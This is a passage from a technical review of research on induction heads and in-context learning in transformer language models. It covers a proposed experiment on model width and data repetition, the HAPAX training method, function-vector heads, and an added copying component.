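A better experiment would vary width and the amount of unique text independently while keeping the number of updates fixed. CC100, a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024 would be a good starting point, because the onset for a two-layer model is already known to be around update 3,200. A run of 20,000 updates would give slower models about six times that long. Each run would process about 330 million tokens, either all new or drawn from a sample of 10 or 100 million. The smallest sample would be repeated about 33 times.

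The main models would have two layers and a width of 64, 128, 256 or 768. Additional 12-layer models with a width of 768 would show whether depth helps at the same width. Training the five architectures on three amounts of text with three seeds would take 45 runs and 15 billion tokens in total, about half of what Aoyama and colleagues used for their main GPT-2 runs.

The learning rate should stay constant after a short warm-up, so that the length of the run can't affect the onset. Short preliminary runs could find a suitable rate for each width, since a single rate might disadvantage the narrow models. With eight heads at every width, each head in the narrowest model would have only 8 dimensions, so the experiment should also include a version of that model with two larger heads.

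Each run needs a checkpoint every 100 updates up to update 5,000 and less often after that. At every checkpoint, the researchers would record the best prefix-matching and previous-token scores, recall accuracy and mean rank. They would repeat the output tests with the second copy shuffled, which removes the advantage of induction but not that of remembering which tokens occurred. Both the highest score during training and the final score matter, because induction heads can form and then weaken.

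If the narrow models failed with every amount of text while the wider ones succeeded, the likely cause would be width. If every architecture failed on 10 million tokens but succeeded on 330 million, the likely cause would be too little unique text. If only narrow models trained on little text failed, neither explanation would be sufficient alone, perhaps because memorising uses capacity that a wider model can spare.

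Two more runs on 100 million tokens, with a batch size of 512 and a constant learning rate, would test the arithmetic above. A run that stopped after one pass should show no induction, and a run that continued for eight passes should start to show it during the fifth. If the second run also showed no induction, repeated text would be a much more likely cause, and a third run with the same number of updates on new text could confirm it.

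## What remains when copying is suppressed or built in

A small model without induction can't copy reliably from its context, but it may still use the context in other ways, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Ordinary training runs can't show whether it does, because a model that stopped training before induction appeared also lacks whatever else it would have learned later. Researchers have therefore removed the reward for copying during training or added a component that copies.

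### Training that never rewards a correct copy

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method called HAPAX, named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. The model trains on ordinary text, but the loss excludes a token if it and the token before it have already occurred as a pair in the same context. In "K R T M K R", the loss excludes the second R because "K R" has occurred before, but includes the second K because "M K" is new.

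Two models with 1 billion parameters were trained on The Pile using the settings of the Pythia models, one normally and one with HAPAX. Each model was trained on 41.7 billion tokens in 19,900 updates. HAPAX excluded 13.2 billion of these tokens (31.7%) from the loss.

To test copying, the researchers showed each model 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24 and asked it to predict the 25th. At update 5,000, the ordinary model was right 93.7% of the time and the HAPAX model 13.3%. A third model, which ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, reached 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from doesn't explain the loss of copying. The HAPAX model's accuracy was 86% below the ordinary model's at update 5,000 and 66% below it by the end of training, so HAPAX reduced copying but didn't eliminate it.

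Fewer heads also reached high prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 0.8 at some point, most after a sudden rise. In the HAPAX model only one did, after a gradual rise over 1,800 updates. Two more pairs of runs with other random seeds gave 8 and 9 such heads with ordinary training, and 1 and 2 with HAPAX.

HAPAX in effect trains the model to avoid copying, beyond just making copying useless. No token that still counts toward the loss has followed the current token earlier in the context. Repeated tokens are still frequent, but their reliability is zero, so a model can lower its loss by making all their earlier successors less probable.

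Some of the prefix matching that remained in the HAPAX model may serve to suppress copying, since a head has to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence before it can suppress that token. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in this model, six made the correct token less probable, compared with two in the ordinary model. Şahin and colleagues suggest instead that previous-token heads form for other reasons and that some later heads tend towards prefix matching from the start. When they inserted the output of an early layer with previous-token heads into an untrained model, the highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This supports their explanation, but the effect is small.

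### Tasks whose answers are not in the context

The main test used 34 tasks in which the model sees five examples and must produce an answer of its own, such as the capital of a new country. The researchers also trained a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters on 52.4 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy in percent. In the rows marked "excluded", none of the five examples has the same answer as the test question.

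| Tasks | Right answer among the examples | 1B, ordinary | 1B, HAPAX | 2.8B, ordinary | 2.8B, HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | possible | 20.6 | 19.5 | 23.0 | 25.2 |
| All 34 | excluded | 15.1 | 22.1 | 18.4 | 30.3 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | possible | 30.3 | 39.8 | 36.1 | 41.8 |
| Translation of single words (8) | possible | 4.3 | 6.1 | 9.6 | 13.3 |
| Whole passages (3) | possible | 39.2 | 9.4 | 41.2 | 23.2 |
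| Whole passages (3) | excluded | 4.7 | 18.1 | 12.7 | 55.6 |

The models did better on most tasks with five examples than with one, so they were not relying only on stored knowledge. HAPAX seems far ahead when the right answer is excluded from the earlier examples, but this control favors it. The same punctuation comes before every answer in a prompt, so the earlier answers are the tokens that HAPAX trains a model to avoid. Avoiding them helps when none of them can be right.

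The sentiment task, which has only two labels, shows how strong this effect can be. The larger HAPAX model scored 28.8% under normal conditions, well below the 50% expected from guessing. When all five examples had the opposite label, it scored 86.7%.

The tasks on word forms and translation are better evidence, because their answers rarely recur among the examples and excluding the cases where they do hardly changes the scores. The HAPAX models did better on both groups at both sizes. They may have gained something by not mistakenly repeating an example's answer. Still, their scores would probably have been lower if these tasks depended heavily on induction.

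HAPAX also didn't delay learning from examples. With the right answer excluded, both kinds of model in the runs with other seeds stayed below 3% accuracy until update 3,000 and then improved together. In the ordinary models, the in-context learning score had already peaked at update 1,600, about 3 billion tokens earlier. A small model whose training stops before induction appears would therefore probably fail at these tasks too, but not necessarily because it lacks induction.

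The HAPAX models did much worse than ordinary models on tasks whose answers do appear in the prompt. When asked to repeat the first of three words, the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model was right 94.9% of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1%. At 2.8 billion parameters, HAPAX did worse on all 28 tasks of this kind. The damage evidently extends to other kinds of copying, since some of these tasks need more than basic induction. In "red car tree: red, pen cloud door:", for example, the right answer is "pen", which has never followed a colon.

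A stricter version of HAPAX also dropped pairs that merely resembled earlier ones, which removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss. Copying fell by 89%, and average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%. Şahin and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the removal of useful training signal, which is plausible, but their control with randomly chosen tokens matches only the milder version. The evidence that these abilities survive is therefore good when copying is greatly reduced but weaker when it is nearly absent.

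### Two measures called in-context learning

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, had already questioned the importance of induction heads by removing heads from 12 trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct examples, and measured how much this helped the model answer correctly.

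Yin and Steinhardt then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both induction and function-vector scores, but heads that scored high on one usually scored fairly high on the other. They therefore repeated the test, removing induction heads but keeping the top function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, this lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

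The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them by their effect on tasks with examples but selected induction heads by their attention on random sequences. They used different tasks for selection and testing, which reduces this advantage but may not remove it. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects, so induction may matter more for learning from examples in small models than in large ones. The HAPAX models are too large to test this.

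Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, while the reverse never happens. They suggest that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. The HAPAX results weaken this idea, because function-vector heads developed in a model with hardly any strong induction heads, although a few weak ones might still be enough to help.

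Strengthening copying instead of suppressing it leads to a similar conclusion. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short random sequences and their copies into the training text of models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters, keeping computation fixed. This reliably strengthened induction heads but didn't consistently improve performance on tasks with examples. At 1 billion parameters, the best variant averaged 24.3% on standard benchmarks, compared with 24.2% for the model trained only on natural text. The natural-text model did best on simple tasks such as capitalising a word.

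However, Sabry and Belz also found that removing the strongest induction heads did more damage than removing random ones, especially in the models trained only on natural text. Since induction and function-vector scores are correlated, a comparison with random heads can't show which property caused the damage.

Olsson and colleagues could give a good reply to much of this criticism. Their 2022 experiments measured how much the loss falls over the course of the context, not accuracy on tasks with examples, and later results on that measure largely support them. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the in-context learning score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as model size increased.

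HAPAX provides stronger support because it intervenes during training. In the runs with other seeds, the ordinary models' score settled at 0.42 nats, close to the 0.4 nats of the 2022 models. The HAPAX models' score stayed near zero until update 1,800 and then became negative. Şahin and colleagues also recomputed the score using only texts in which copying could predict neither token 50 nor token 500. On these texts, the ordinary model's score did not jump suddenly and was statistically indistinguishable from the HAPAX model's. The abrupt rise in the 2022 models' score therefore seems to be mostly a rise in copying.

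The share of the total benefit that comes from copying must depend on the text. At 1,024 tokens, The Pile has about 0.36 repeated pairs per token and CC100 about 0.06, so induction could account for most of the score on The Pile and much less on CC100. The negative score under HAPAX also exaggerates the contribution of induction, because those models learned to avoid copying. The reply therefore supports the 2022 claim about falling loss, but it doesn't show that learning a task from examples depends on induction.

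### Better copying with fewer induction heads

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, published in October 2026, added a copying component after a transformer's last layer. It compares the current position's vector with the vectors of all positions so far and gives each position a weight. Adding up the weights of positions that hold the same token gives a probability p_copy for every token in the context. The model combines this with its usual prediction:

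p(v) = (1 − λ) · p_usual(v) + λ · p_copy(v)

λ = c · (1 − s)

Here c is the probability the model assigns to a special copy token, and s is the weight the component assigns to a "nothing to copy" option. The model learns both from the ordinary loss, without labels for when to copy.

The component can replace the second half of the induction circuit, but the transformer still has to record the previous token at each position.

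Godey and Artzi trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens and tested them on random sequences repeated once. With 64 tokens in each half, the models with the component had 4 heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.3, compared with 13 to 15 out of 768 in ordinary models. Yet the models with the component copied better. Those with full attention in at least some layers predicted the second half almost perfectly at every length tested, while ordinary models got worse as the sequences grew. With 1,024 tokens in each half, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8 nats, worse than the 10.8 nats of a uniform guess over the vocabulary, even though the whole sequence was only half as long as its training context.

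Godey and Artzi favour the explanation that the copying component gives the error signal a second path during training. At the output layer, the signal for tens of thousands of vocabulary tokens has to pass through a vector of at most 2,048 numbers, and most of it is lost. When they blocked the second path in a model with 135 million parameters, the component's improvement in loss shrank from 0.031 to 0.008 nats. When they trained on single bytes, with a vocabulary smaller than the vector, the component brought no improvement.

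This could matter for narrow models with large vocabularies. An ordinary model with vectors of 576 numbers and a vocabulary of 512,000 reached only 34% accuracy on a task of repeating one symbol, whereas the same model with the component solved it. This suggests that a small model's output layer can limit copying even when its attention heads could do the task. The result doesn't establish a minimum width for induction, because repeating one symbol doesn't require matching a pair.

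### What a count of heads can miss

Head counts can also be misleading in standard transformers, which have no built-in copying component. Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried adding a penalty for prefix matching to the loss. Prefix-matching scores fell, but the model could still copy random sequences because its heads had learned to attend one position beyond the usual target and retrieve the right token from there. The models that Aoyama and colleagues trained on artificial text without local dependency may have done the same, since they copied despite low prefix-matching scores.

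In another attempt, Şahin and colleagues reset the weights of every head that scored above 0.3 in a 160-million-parameter model. Training then produced three times as many induction heads as in an ordinary run. The model still learned to copy as long as copying helped it predict the text.

Counting heads therefore shows how a model copies, but measuring how well it copies requires testing its output. A model in a small replication may still copy by another route even if no head passes the threshold, so a claim that the ability is missing needs an output test. Good copying also doesn't prove that the standard circuit is present. Proving that requires evidence of where the heads attend and what happens when researchers remove them.

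The count also depends on which parts of a model the researchers examine. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour, so the copying component may well qualify even though it sits outside the attention layers. Applying the prefix-matching formula to the component's own weights would show whether induction has decreased in Godey and Artzi's models or only moved to the output.
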